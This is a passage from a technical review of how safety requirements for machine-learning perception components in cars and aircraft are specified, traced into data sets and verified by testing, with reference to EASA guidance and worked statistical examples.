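A single threshold for the whole ODD can hide poor performance in rare conditions. If a detector finds 95% of markings in sunshine and 50% in rain, and 5% of the test pictures show rain, its overall recall is about 0.93, which passes a threshold of 0.910.

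Shahbeigi and colleagues therefore divide the ODD into partial operational domains, each with a more specific set of conditions. They arrange the conditions as a tree, with branches for scenery, environment and moving objects. Engineers start with one domain, such as a highway in sunshine, and write performance requirements for it. They then change a condition, such as sun to rain, and link the requirements to the new domain too. They continue until the domains together cover everything in the ODD that could affect the model.

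Ten conditions with three values each have 59,049 combinations, so the engineers have to leave some conditions out. Domain experts help decide which conditions to include. For example, road surface quality affects lane detection, but air temperature may not. The engineers record the conditions they leave out so that a reviewer can compare the domains with the full ODD.

The approach treats robustness as meeting performance requirements under varied conditions. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), which Hawkins also helped to write, instead calls for separate performance and robustness requirements. Combining them is useful because it gives "robust" a definite meaning, such as the same recall in rain as in sunshine.

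However, merging the domains may hide missing combinations. If a team has examined dry days, wet days and dry nights, the merged tree contains day, night, dry and wet. It looks complete even though nobody has considered a wet night, when reflections on the road may be worst. Besides the merged tree, the team needs to keep a list of the combinations it has examined.

The component will also receive inputs that belong to none of the domains. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) requires a pedestrian-detection component to perform satisfactorily in normal conditions and also to reject input that does not resemble its training data, so that the car does not brake for pedestrians who are not there.

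### Confirming a sign from 12 images

Pai's airport example handles the relation between frames differently. The safety assessment allows the component to miss a sign in at most two of every 10,000 taxi operations. Since the component needs six detections in 12 images, it fails if the model misses the sign in seven or more. If *p* is the chance of a miss in one image and the images are independent, the chance of failure is

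Σ<sub>*i*=7…12</sub> C(12, *i*) *p*<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>12−*i*</sup>

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images from 12. The result reaches two in 10,000 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the model's limit at 0.1, which leaves a margin and gives a failure chance of about one in 20,000.

Images taken during one approach to a sign are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. Suppose the model detects nine out of ten signs in every image of them but never detects the tenth, which is faded. It misses the sign in 10% of images, so it meets the model requirement, but the component also misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the permitted rate.

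Pai argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting the requirements but not for verifying them. Engineers have to test with realistic image sequences and check the component's limit of two in 10,000 as well as the model's limit of one in ten. The division is sound as long as nobody treats the model's result as proof that the component is safe. The lane-centring case also needs tests on sequences, because only they can reveal a run of 143 bad frames.

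The model's limit also depends on the ordinary software around it. If the component needed only five detections, the formula would allow the model to miss about 17% of images. But the component would also confirm false signs more easily, which the calculation leaves out because it covers only cases where a sign is present. Pai acknowledges that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic.

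### Counting only dangerous errors

Recall and precision weight all errors equally, although missing a car 10 m away is usually more dangerous than missing one 200 m away. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) starts from particular hazards and works out which sequences of errors could cause them.

One of their examples is a car waiting to turn left while another approaches. If the perception component fails to detect the approaching car, or misjudges its position for long enough, the waiting car may turn into its path. The probability of a crash from this hazard is the product of three quantities:

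- how often the car is in this situation
- how likely the dangerous sequence of errors is in that situation
- how likely a crash is once the sequence has occurred

Engineers then break down the middle quantity by the conditions that affect perception. Suppose it rains during 10% of left turns, and the dangerous sequence occurs once in 10,000 rainy turns. Suppose also that 1% of approaching cars have highly reflective paint, and the sequence occurs once in 100 encounters with them. The reflective cars then contribute ten times as much risk as the rain, even though they are much rarer.

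The last step connects sequences to single frames, using a formula that Salay and colleagues vary with the cause of the error. Position errors caused by rain may be independent from frame to frame, but errors caused by a reflective surface continue for as long as the car is in view. Varying the formula is more realistic than applying one growth rate to every error, but it requires much more knowledge, because the team needs a probability for each situation and condition and a defensible formula for each cause.

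The resulting metrics count only errors that can contribute to a hazard, such as missed vehicles within 20 m. A new version of a detector could improve its overall recall and still do worse on these metrics. The method also includes an allowance for unlisted hazards. Salay and colleagues suggest basing this allowance on a US classification that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, but note that this assumes automated cars will crash in the same ways as human-driven cars.

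A requirement can also limit the size of every error instead of how often errors occur. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses perception contracts, which set a range of allowed readings for each true state of the vehicle. If a car is 0.2 m left of centre, the contract might allow any reading from 0.1 m right to 0.5 m left. Engineers prove that the controller keeps the car in its lane for every reading in that range. They must also show that the trained model's readings stay within the range.

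Such a contract avoids the problem with averages, because a single large error violates it. Even a rigorous proof about the controller applies only in environments where the contract holds. Engineers still need evidence that low sun or worn paint will not push a reading outside the range, or they have to exclude those conditions.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) also recommends contracts, in which the component guarantees certain properties whenever its inputs satisfy stated assumptions. A guarantee can cover confidence scores as well as detection. For example, it might require that about 80% of the objects the model reports with a confidence score of 0.8 are real. This would be useful to a braking system that uses the score to decide how hard to brake.

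### Specifying part of a concept

All these measures compare the model's answer with a correct one, but a concept such as "pedestrian" has no complete specification. A person pushing a bicycle probably counts, but a person sitting on a stationary scooter is a less clear case. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. Labelling web pages differs from labelling street scenes, but the result suggests that some measured errors may be disagreements about what the concept includes.

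Engineers can still specify part of the behaviour. Salay and Czarnecki propose that every safety requirement for a learned function should contain the strongest partial specification developers can write, and requirements on the data. For a pedestrian detector, a partial specification might include a plausible range of heights and a rule that a person does not move ten metres between frames.

*ROAD-R* (2022) tested the idea on road videos by adding logical rules about which labels can occur together. One such rule might be that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) explains that the data set has 41 possible labels and that its developers trained six leading models of the time on it. The models violated the rules most of the time, and none had a way to take them into account. *ROAD-R* also describes ways to build the rules into a model.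 Models built this way always obeyed the rules and performed better.

That is good evidence that partial specifications can improve a model. But the rules only require its answers to be consistent, so a model that reports every red light as green would still satisfy the traffic-light rule.

Human vision is another partial standard. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe a proposal that a model should recognise an object in an altered image whenever a person still can. Engineers can use this to decide how much blur or rotation a detector must tolerate without having to define the object. The standard is less useful at night or in fog, where people also miss things and a safe system may need to do better.

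### Requirements that change during development

In their survey, Shahbeigi and Hawkins found little work that systematically derives requirements for learned components from system safety. They found no agreed definition of robustness, and industry had not widely adopted the tools researchers had proposed. They also cautioned that high recall does not by itself make a component safe, because the consequences of a miss depend on where it happens.

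Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 16 people who work on vehicle perception, 13 from companies and three from research institutes. They describe requirements becoming outdated as the models change. When a team retrains a detector or adds an ability, such as predicting where a pedestrian will go, the written thresholds can still describe the earlier version. New expectations about timing and confidence may never become written requirements, so nobody designs tests for them.

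Two interviewees also described different ways to judge a model. One, an engineer, said that a new version may get worse at something if this is "justified by an improvement somewhere else" that matters more. The other judges a model by its accuracy in the worst scenario. A detector that improves in daylight but gets worse in fog could pass under the first rule and fail under the second. The interviews cannot show how common either practice is, but they suggest that a requirement should state how to combine results from different conditions.

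Some changes to requirements are deliberate. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, use failures in simulation to revise the requirements for an automatic braking system. They begin with a standard relation from requirements engineering:

*D*, *S* ⊨ *R*

If the assumptions *D* about the surroundings are true, a system built to the specification *S* satisfies the requirements *R*. One program generates many street scenes, varying the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction and the weather, and searches for scenes in which a car fails to brake properly. It found failures with small children, with people crossing from left to right, and in bad weather.

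The team then decides which part of the relation to change. It can improve the model or the braking logic (*S*), state more precisely what people need (*R*), or make an assumption about the surroundings explicit (*D*). Bennaceur and colleagues treat extreme fog as a sign that the team has not properly limited where the system should operate. They do not claim that their search finds every failure, since it covers only the kinds of variation somebody has included.

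Changing *D* or *R* is sometimes the right response, but it can also remove a failure from the records without making anyone safer. If a braking system fails to detect small children, the team could exclude roads where children cross from the ODD. The records would then show the requirement as met, but the car would still need a reliable way to recognise those roads and stay off them.

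## Tracing requirements into data sets

Engineers can trace a requirement into the data even when they cannot trace it into a model's weights. To do so, they need written requirements for the data and records showing that the data meet them.

### Examples as requirements

Some engineers treat the data themselves as requirements. Mattioli and colleagues, who work in a French industrial research programme, write that the data in supervised learning "could be considered as detailed requirements" of what the component should do. They extend the idea to the model's structure, parameters and hyperparameters. Durand and colleagues recommend linking requirements to the data for a similar reason. The National Academies also write that "ML components are specified by their training data."

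Treating training examples as requirements makes sense. If two engineers disagree about whether a snow-covered runway counts as a runway, the labels on the snowy pictures will largely determine what the model does. But examples differ from requirements in several ways.

An example specifies the right answer for only one input. Suppose engineers train a model to do the altitude switch's comparison, using 1,500 and 1,900 feet as examples of "below" and 2,100 and 2,500 feet as examples of "above". The written requirement, "below 2,000 feet", determines the answer for every altitude, but the examples don't determine it between 1,900 and 2,100 feet, so one trained model might put the threshold at 1,950 feet and another at 2,050. Because the input is a single number, the engineers can add examples until this gap is too small to matter, but they can't do the same when the inputs are images with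 a million pixels.

Counting the settings and random seeds as requirements too would remove the ambiguity, but a reviewer cannot judge whether a random seed is right for landing at dusk. EASA put the point more cautiously in September 2026, telling aviation authorities that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process.

Labels also contain mistakes. If 1% of the labels on 60,000 pictures are wrong, the set contains 600 false "requirements". EASA lists annotation errors among the problems applicants should look for, especially in hand-labelled data, but gives no typical rate. Scattered errors may have little effect on training because the correct labels outnumber them, and the model is better for not reproducing them. But it will probably reproduce a consistent error, such as boxes that always include the taxiway at one airport. A model that matches every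 label has probably memorised the mistakes too, whereas ordinary software that met only 99% of its detailed requirements would be considered defective.

A better candidate for the detailed requirement is a statement about the data set, such as how many dusk pictures it must contain and how people should label them. Engineers can write such a statement, review it and link it to the higher-level requirement. The data set then takes the place of the design. In their process, Mattioli and colleagues derive data requirements from the subsystem's requirements and its ODD, and want them to be verifiable and consistent with the requirements on the model.

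### Four properties of a data set

Data requirements mostly concern four properties:

- **Relevance:** the data resemble what the component will receive in its intended use. Pictures from a drone at 200 feet are of little use for a camera in an airliner's nose.
- **Completeness:** the data include every condition in the ODD that could affect the component.
- **Accuracy:** the measurements and labels are right.
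- **Balance:** the proportions of different conditions suit the purpose of the data set.

The list is not standard. Mattioli and colleagues find no consensus on what data quality consists of, and reproduce a classification with eight groups of properties. They also observe that data sets tend to be unbalanced, but none of the eight groups covers balance.

Balance needs the most care because it can conflict with representativeness, which for EASA means that the data follow the right distribution. Suppose 2% of landings are on snowy runways, and a detector misses 5% of runways in snow and 1% otherwise. A representative test set of 1,000 pictures has only 20 with snow, and there is a 36% chance that the detector gets all 20 right. If 500 of the 1,000 pictures had snow, the test would reveal the weakness, but the overall error rate would be about 3%, compared with 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.08%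 in service. Durand and colleagues propose including the rare cases in the test set and weighting them by how often they occur. The data requirements should state the proportions for the training and test sets separately, along with any weights.

### From an ODD attribute to a test slice

The runway detector described earlier had a requirement, MLC-7, to find the runway at dusk from three miles away. The table shows the records that would connect MLC-7 to a test result. The last record is a test slice, the part of the test set that shares a particular condition. The details are illustrative.

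| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| ODD attribute ODD-4 | Light level, including dusk (sun up to 6° below the horizon) |
| Data requirement DR-11 | At least 8,000 dusk pictures from at least 20 airports, 1,000 of them in the test set |
| Collected samples | 9,000 pictures, each with its time, position, camera and flight |
| Label rule LR-3 | Mark the corners of the landing surface, starting at the threshold markings |
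| Test slice TS-11 | The 1,200 dusk pictures in the test set, with separate results |

When the operator in the earlier example asks for night landings, the engineers can follow the link from ODD-4 to DR-11, the data requirement they have to change. The link from DR-11 to the pictures works only if somebody recorded when and where the aircraft's camera took each one. Durand and colleagues would keep the time, location and aircraft attitude under version control with the picture and its labels, and would treat every label correction as a formal engineering change.

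The label rule is easy to overlook. On some runways the pavement begins several hundred feet before the landing threshold, the point where aircraft may land. One annotator might mark the start of the pavement and another the threshold, and each label would look reasonable by itself. A model trained on both kinds of label would learn a mixture of the two, and its test results would depend partly on who labelled the test pictures.

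Engineers can also follow the links backwards to find pictures that meet no data requirement. Such a picture is harder to set aside than an orphan function in ordinary code, because training may adjust every weight in response to it. Most pictures serve several requirements, such as those for dusk, wet runways and a distance of three miles. A team that deletes 500 blurred pictures therefore has to recount the data for each requirement they served.

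### EASA's data-management objectives

EASA has applicants write the data requirements alongside the component's other requirements. The data requirements cover the four properties above, the origin of the data, the labelling process, protection against corruption, and how independent the training, validation and test sets must be. Eight data-management objectives follow. The applicant identifies sources and collects data that match the ODD, then checks the labels. It defines and documents how it prepares the data, including any quantities it calculates from them, and divides the data into the three sets. It verifies the data against the requirements throughout.

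Data preparation can remove or corrupt examples that were collected to meet a requirement. EASA allows applicants to remove outliers but warns that people and tools can introduce errors when they do. For example, a team that discards very dark pictures as camera faults may lose the darkest dusk approaches, which were the hardest to collect. EASA therefore expects applicants to check after each transformation that the data still meet their requirements. It also wants an unambiguous trace from the final sets back to the source data, with every operation reproducible. If another organisation supplied the data, the applicant may start the trace at a later stage, provided it explains how the supplier managed the data until then.

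The eighth objective is a final check that the ODD and the data sets were appropriate. Applicants can complete it only after they have verified the inference model on its target hardware, though they may start earlier. They confirm that they identified the input space correctly, reassess the ODD, and check that the test set covers all of it. The earlier checks compare the data with the ODD, so they cannot reveal a mistake in the ODD itself. The final check might, but reviewers who work from the same list of attributes may repeat an omission. They are more likely to notice it if testing has produced failures that no listed attribute explains.

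### Counting combinations

EASA suggests that the applicant check completeness by dividing the space of conditions into boxes and counting the examples in each. If the engineers describe the detector's ODD with eight attributes, such as light, rain, runway surface and distance, and divide each into four values, there are 4<sup>8</sup> = 65,536 boxes. The detector's 60,000 pictures would leave at least 5,536 of them empty, and in practice far more, because pictures from one approach share most of their conditions. Finer divisions make the problem worse, since eight values for each attribute would give about 16.8 million boxes.

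Some boxes should be empty, because an uncovered runway cannot be dry in heavy rain. For each group of empty boxes, the team needs to record whether the conditions cannot occur together, the ODD excludes them, or nobody has collected the images yet.

Covering every pair of values takes far fewer cases. Any two attributes have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, and each case contains only one of them, so the team needs at least 16 cases. Sixteen are enough for up to five attributes, but eight attributes need more. With exactly 16 cases, each pair of values would appear once, so two cases could agree on at most one attribute. Each value would appear in four cases, so any given case would share its value of each attribute with three others. With eight attributes, those would be 3 × 8 = 24 different cases, but there are only 15 others. Thirty-two cases are enough for eight attributes.

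| Coverage of eight attributes | Cases needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every value | 4 | Failures that need two particular conditions together |
| Every pair of values | Between 17 and 32 | Failures that need three conditions together |
| Every combination | 65,536 | Differences within a combination, and attributes nobody listed |

Pair coverage would expose a detector that always fails on wet runways at dusk, but it could easily miss one that fails only when the runway lights are also off. Any three attributes have 64 combinations of values, so 32 cases cover at most half of them. EASA asks applicants to confirm that they evaluated the trained model with "a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters", but does not specify how finely to divide each parameter. An applicant who divides light into two levels needs fewer cases than one who divides it into ten, but learns less from them.

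Even full coverage shows only that each combination has at least one example, which may not represent the variation within that combination. For example, dusk lasts about half an hour, but a single picture shows only one moment of it.

These counts don't help with an attribute that nobody listed. Suppose insects on the camera lens affect the detector, but all the pictures came from clean lenses. The team could fill all 65,536 boxes and report complete coverage. If it then added lens dirt as a ninth attribute with four values, there would be 262,144 boxes, and the same pictures would fill a quarter of them. Teams that build up partial operational domains record the conditions they leave out, but only the ones somebody thought of.

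### Deriving the ODD from the operating concept

To make such omissions less likely, Werner, of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), derives the component's ODD from a description of how people will use the whole system. The team first describes the users, their tasks and a set of operating scenarios, including some outside the intended conditions. It uses the scenarios to list the system's operating conditions and marks each one as included or excluded. It then breaks the system into functions and identifies those that learned components will perform. For each learned component, the team keeps the relevant conditions, converts them into quantities the component receives, and adds the effects of the sensors. Experts then review the result.

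Werner applied the framework to PYCASX, a research collision-avoidance system that uses one neural network for vertical advice and another for horizontal advice. The system operates between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, but the vertical network uses only the difference in height between the two aircraft. Each aircraft may climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the network's time horizon is 60 seconds, so two aircraft can close a vertical gap of at most 10,000 feet in that time. The network's operational design domain (ODD) uses this figure as its limit, which a reviewer can trace back to the climb and descent rates and the time horizon.

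An earlier operational design domain for the same kind of system consisted of six numerical ranges. Werner's table for the horizontal network has 18 attributes, including aircraft type. Werner points out that without this attribute, the data could include helicopters. Under the framework, a team assumes that any attribute missing from the table has no effect on the component and must validate that assumption.

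A data set can include an attribute but give it an unrealistic value. The PYCASX tables include the pilot's reaction time but set it to zero, in line with earlier research, and assume that GPS has no errors. An aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute gains about 167 feet in five seconds, so if the pilot takes five seconds to react, the aircraft will be well below the height that the data assume.

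The framework also has a column for the distribution of each attribute. Werner considers distributions necessary under EASA's guidance and criticises the six-range ODD for lacking them. The PYCASX tables give a distribution only for attributes with a constant value. The other distributions have to wait until the team has collected the data. If the team then copies them from those data, the data will automatically match the ODD, and comparing the two cannot reveal whether the data are unrepresentative.

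Werner judged that the framework fully met eight of the 11 requirements taken from EASA's objectives and partly met the other three, including the set of ODD parameters. The example was favourable because standards already describe the operating conditions of collision-avoidance systems and the networks approximate a known table. Werner recommends trying the framework on a function that depends more on collected data. A camera function would be a harder test, because the team would have to work out which features of a scene matter to the network.

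### Measuring completeness and representativeness

Once a team has an ODD, it has to judge whether the data match it. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports on two years of research into this and related problems by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis for EASA. They tried methods on small practice data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

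One method, principal component analysis, compresses each example into two or three numbers so that engineers can plot the whole data set. Clusters and holes in the plot may mean that some conditions have too many or too few examples. Another method compares the examples in two sets, such as the training and test sets, for similarity. For a single quantity such as brightness, engineers can use ordinary statistical tests to compare the data with the expected distribution. EASA says such tests may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list every background that might appear in one.

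The MLEAP Consortium identified more than 15 factors that influence completeness and representativeness, including the technical requirements, the development process and other aspects of data quality. No method it tested could isolate even a few of them. An engineer who finds a gap in a plot must therefore still work out whether the ODD, the collection or the labelling caused it, or whether it is harmless. The methods gave usable results for tables of numbers and for images, but not for speech. The consortium called the results encouraging and rejected few methods, but found that none was sufficient alone and all needed careful expert analysis.

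A plot of the collected data also doesn't label what is missing. If no picture contains snow, for example, the plot may not have a visible gap. The consortium uses the ODD to guide collection before training, and the trained model to find weaknesses in the data afterwards. If the model does badly on concrete runways, for example, the team may collect more pictures of them. But this check also depends on having at least a few such pictures.

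A year later, the National Academies listed the lack of tools first among research gaps and called for better ones to specify data requirements and collect data that meets them. They say a team often collects an initial data set, studies it to learn how the surroundings vary, and combines the findings with a top-down analysis of the operational design domain (ODD). The trace links then have to work in both directions from the start, because a discovery in the data may add an attribute to the ODD, which leads to new data requirements.

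### Simulated and altered pictures

A team can fill gaps in a data set with synthetic data, either by rotating, flipping or cropping real pictures or by generating new ones in a simulator. The National Academies add that large generative models can contribute training data. EASA accepts synthetic data but would ideally have applicants build the test set from real data and add synthetic examples where appropriate, such as for flight at the edge of what the aircraft can do. For networks that approximate an existing high-fidelity model, EASA allows all the test data to come from that model.

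A simulated picture of a wet runway counts toward coverage just as a real one does, but it is evidence about wet runways only if the simulator renders them realistically. Durand and colleagues therefore want teams to validate any simulator with flight tests. The data requirement should state how many pictures must be real, and each simulated picture needs a link to the version of the simulator that made it.

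Carelessly mixing simulated and real pictures can train the model on the wrong feature. If all the wet runways are simulated and all the dry ones are real, the model may learn to recognise the simulator's style instead of water. Simulation also does little to address unlisted attributes, because a programmer who never thought of insects on the lens will not have put them in the simulator.

### Models trained on somebody else's data

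Many vision projects begin with a pretrained model, which another organisation has trained on a large, general collection of images. Engineers adapt this model to their own task through transfer learning. The early layers detect general features such as edges and colours, so engineers usually freeze those layers and retrain only the last ones on their own images.

EASA applies nearly all its data-management objectives to the pictures used for retraining, so engineers can link a requirement about dusk to the dusk pictures in that set. The frozen layers, however, were trained on the original collection, which may have contained few pictures taken at dusk. If 20 million of a network's 22 million weights are frozen, the project's own data determined only the other 2 million, or about 9%.

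An applicant can also buy a finished model and use it unchanged. The applicant must first assess whether the model's intended behaviour, ODD, performance and documentation suit the new use, and must also analyse and deactivate the functions it does not need. If a model recognises 80 kinds of object and the applicant wants only aircraft, it can easily discard the other 79 outputs, but the layers that all 80 outputs share remain and still affect how the model recognises aircraft.

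For a bought-in model, EASA has the applicant prepare only a test set. For many of the training objectives, the applicant can rely on the seller's documents, which may include a datasheet describing the training data. If the documents are inadequate, the applicant must meet those objectives itself, which may be impossible without the data. The applicant also may not know whether the seller trained the model on public images that are in the test set. Taking new images for the test set after the seller has frozen the model avoids this overlap.

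Durand and colleagues recommend keeping the same version records for open-source pretrained models as for a project's own, so that a team could in theory reproduce the pretrained models. They also note that large corporations usually develop these models on very expensive computing infrastructure, so few integrators could afford to repeat the training even with all the data. The records would still help integrators check which conditions the original pictures covered. Without them, an integrator whose model fails on the dusk slice cannot find out whether dusk pictures were missing, mislabelled or too few. The integrator can retrain the model on its own pictures, exclude dusk from the ODD, or buy a different model.

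## What testing can show about a learned component

Tests on the right side of the V-model show less about a learned model than about ordinary code. Nobody can tell from a network's weights which images it treats alike, so a correct answer on one image of a runway at dusk is weak evidence that the network will be correct on an image of another runway.

Requirements-based testing is still useful. A runway detector has to return four corners in a fixed order, answer within its time limit, and report no runway when something covers the lens. Engineers can write an ordinary test case for each of these, link it to the requirement and record a pass or a fail. But passing on a single picture shows little about MLC-7, the requirement to find the runway at dusk from three miles away. Its test case has to be a set of pictures, and the result is the proportion in which the detector finds the runway.

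### EASA's verification objectives

EASA sets seven objectives for verifying a trained model, numbered LM-08 to LM-14. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrative.

| Objective | What the applicant examines | Runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| LM-08 | Mean and spread of the errors on the training data (bias and variance) | Errors are larger on all wet runways, which suggests a systematic cause |
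| LM-09 | Performance on the test set | Share of runways found, reported to the safety assessors |
| LM-10 | Behaviour against each requirement | Dusk pictures for MLC-7, and a check that every requirement has test cases |
| LM-11 | Stability of the learning algorithm | Train again from another random start, or with some labels changed |
| LM-12 | Stability of the trained model across its ODD | Add sensor noise and measure how far the corners move |
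| LM-13 | Robustness in adverse conditions | Snow, fog, pictures from outside the expected range, and pictures designed to mislead |
| LM-14 | Generalisation bounds | Compare the predicted worst case with the test results |

EASA also has applicants repeat the tests of performance, stability and robustness on the inference model.

The two kinds of stability reveal different problems. If four training runs find 93% of runways and a fifth finds 81%, the good results depend partly on the random start, and the next retraining may produce the bad one. Stability of the trained model concerns a single set of weights. An engineer can write it as a condition on any input *x* and a slightly altered version *x*′:

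if |*x*′ − *x*| ≤ ε, then |*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ δ

For the detector, ε might be two grey levels of noise in each pixel and δ a shift of three pixels in a corner. Testing with a few thousand noisy pictures may reveal a violation, but it cannot rule one out.

The component should usually reject pictures from outside its operational design domain (ODD). A team can measure how many of the outside pictures in its test set the component rejects, but it can't use that rate to estimate how often the component will reject others, because statistical estimates need a population to sample from and "everything outside the ODD" doesn't define one.

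### Counting trials without a failure

If a component fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, that chance must be at most 5%:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The factor of 3 depends on the confidence level. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) gives factors from 2.99 at 95% confidence to 9.21 at 99.99%. The table applies both of these factors to targets of different strictness.

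| Target | Failure-free trials, 95% confidence | Failure-free trials, 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Miss at most 5% of damage in aircraft inspections | 59 | 180 |
| Miss a "No Entry" sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations | 15,000 | 46,000 |
| Miss the runway in at most 1 of 10,000 approaches | 30,000 | 92,000 |
| Exceed the lane-centring error limit at most 4.7 × 10<sup>−9</sup> times per hour | 640 million hours | 2 billion hours |

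The runway target is practical to test. Durand and colleagues worked for Xwing, whose cargo airline operated more than 400 flights a week, so it could complete 30,000 approaches in about 75 weeks. A single car would need 73,000 years to test the lane-centring target. Targets like the lane-centring one are common. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives 10<sup>−8</sup> failures per hour for road vehicles and 10<sup>−9</sup> for key aircraft components.

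These are minimum figures because they allow no failures. With one failure, the factor rises from 3.0 to 4.7, and the lane-centring test would need about a billion hours. A component that meets the requirement can also easily fail the test. If its true failure rate is half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance (e<sup>−1.5</sup>) of getting through 3/*p* trials without a failure. At a tenth of the permitted rate, the chance is 74%. A manufacturer who wants to pass at the first attempt therefore needs a component much better than the requirement, or a longer test.

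Splitting the collision rate into parts can reduce the testing required. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) sets separate confidence limits on how often a car meets an obstacle and how often perception fails in those encounters. Suppose a car meets one obstacle per 1,000 miles and may hit at most one per million miles. Perception may then fail in at most one encounter in 1,000. If each limit has 97.5% confidence, both hold with at least 95% confidence. Establishing the perception limit requires about 3,700 encounters without a failure. Engineers can stage those encounters or take them from recordings instead of driving millions of miles, but the result then depends on how closely the staged obstacles resemble those on the road.

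### A measured recall and an hourly rate

The same lane-centring case has a target that is easy to test. The model's recall, the share of real markings it finds, must exceed 0.910. If the model finds 93.0% of the markings in a test, the usual approximation for the number of independent samples at 95% confidence is

*n* ≈ 1.645² × 0.93 × 0.07 / (0.93 − 0.91)² ≈ 440

An exact binomial calculation gives about 580. A team could label either number of pictures in a few days.

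This result provides almost no evidence that the model meets the hourly target. With 440 samples, a team can show that the model misses fewer than 9% of markings overall. The hourly target limits how often the position error lasts for more than 143 frames in a row, so meeting it depends on how the misses cluster, which recall does not measure. In Shahbeigi and colleagues' case study, the permitted error rate per frame could be 0.86 or less than one in a billion, depending on how errors in successive frames were related.

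A low sun on wet asphalt could make the detector follow a reflection instead of the marking. If this affected one frame in 10,000, in episodes of three seconds, a random sample of 440 frames would have about a 4% chance of including an affected frame, and one extra miss would barely change the recall. But at 100 frames a second, the car would have such an episode about every eight hours, which is about 25 million times the permitted rate. More samples would make the estimate of recall more precise but still leave the hourly rate unknown.

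The failure rate measured in testing is also only an estimate of the rate in service. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* notes that the simple form of the measurement treats all inputs as equally likely, so the result depends on which inputs the team tests. For example, if the team tests mostly on clear days, the measured rate will mostly reflect how often the component fails on clear days.

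### Many frames from few flights

All the formulas above assume independent samples, but consecutive video frames are not independent. At 100 frames a second, 440 of them cover only 4.4 seconds of one road, with the same sunlight and road markings.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If *n* samples come in groups of *m*, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, the number of independent samples they are worth is

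*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

The test set of real pictures that Durand and colleagues describe contains 3,488 pictures from nine flights, or about 388 per flight. If ρ, the correlation between results from the same flight, is 0.01, the set gives about as much information as 720 independent pictures. If ρ is 0.1, it gives as much as 88, and if each flight succeeds or fails as a whole, it gives only as much as nine. The team can estimate ρ from its own results, but nine flights are too few for a good estimate.

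Since the requirement allows at most one missed runway in 10,000 approaches, it is natural to count each approach, rather than each picture, as one trial. Nine approaches without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below 28%.

Durand and colleagues instead estimate the failure rate with Bayesian safety validation. A program runs the detector on simulated approaches, choosing each new one to reveal the most about which conditions separate success from failure, and weights the failures by how likely their conditions are in service. They stopped the search early, after 33 rounds, to show what an applicant would do with a bad result. The estimate was 5.8 failures in 1,000 approaches, 58 times the limit. In their example, the applicant could meet the limit by using the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway.

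The method needs far fewer trials than random sampling, but its results depend on how accurate the simulator and the assumed mix of conditions are. This example varied only the distance and the angle of descent. If the real detector fails mainly in glare, an accurate map of failures across those two quantities will not include the main risk. Durand and colleagues suggest flying the test points that the search selects, which would check the simulator where its errors matter most.

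### What happens to a test set after a failure

The 3/*p* rule applies only if the test pictures had no influence on the model, so passing a previously failed test after a fix is weaker evidence for a learned model than for ordinary software. Suppose a detector misses 12 snowy runways in the test set, and the team adds similar pictures to the training data until a new version finds all 12. The pass is evidence that the team fixed those 12 cases, but not that the detector will find snowy runways in new pictures. EASA warns that going back to the data or the training after verification may invalidate the test set and require a new one.

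How much the team loses depends on what the developers learn. If a separate group holds the pictures and reveals only "failed", each attempt gives an inadequate model another chance to pass by luck. With a 5% chance each time, ten attempts can raise the total to as much as 50%. The group can allow for this by planning for *k* attempts and dividing the 5% among them, which gives

*n* ≈ ln(*k*/0.05) / *p*

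Ten attempts raise the factor from 3.0 to 5.3, so the runway target would need 53,000 approaches instead of 30,000. The formula no longer holds once the developers see which pictures the model got wrong, because they can then fit the next model to those pictures.

Engineers who are told only that a component failed don't know what to repair. As a compromise, Durand and colleagues suggest that the certification team may describe the general features of the failures but never release the failing pictures for retraining. Even a description such as "misses on wet concrete at dusk" steers the next version towards this particular test set, and nobody has a simple formula for the effect.

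This is a serious problem for a process that requires repeated verification. EASA's W-shaped process sends the team back to earlier stages after a failure, and Shahbeigi and colleagues would repeat the safety process after any reproducible failure. If each round needed a new set of 30,000 approaches, five rounds would take Xwing's airline about seven years. A team can avoid most of this delay by doing its repeated checks on the validation set and using the test set only when it expects to pass. The old test pictures can no longer support a failure rate, but they are still useful for regression testing, since a new version should find the runways that the previous one found.

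### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on the data the team already has. For one fixed model and *n* independent test pictures, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

With 3,488 independent pictures and 95% confidence, the last term is about 2.1 percentage points.

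Some bounds use the training data instead, so they don't need a separate test set. They have to allow for every model that the training could have produced. If there are *H* possible models, the simplest version is

true error ≤ training error + √((ln *H* + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

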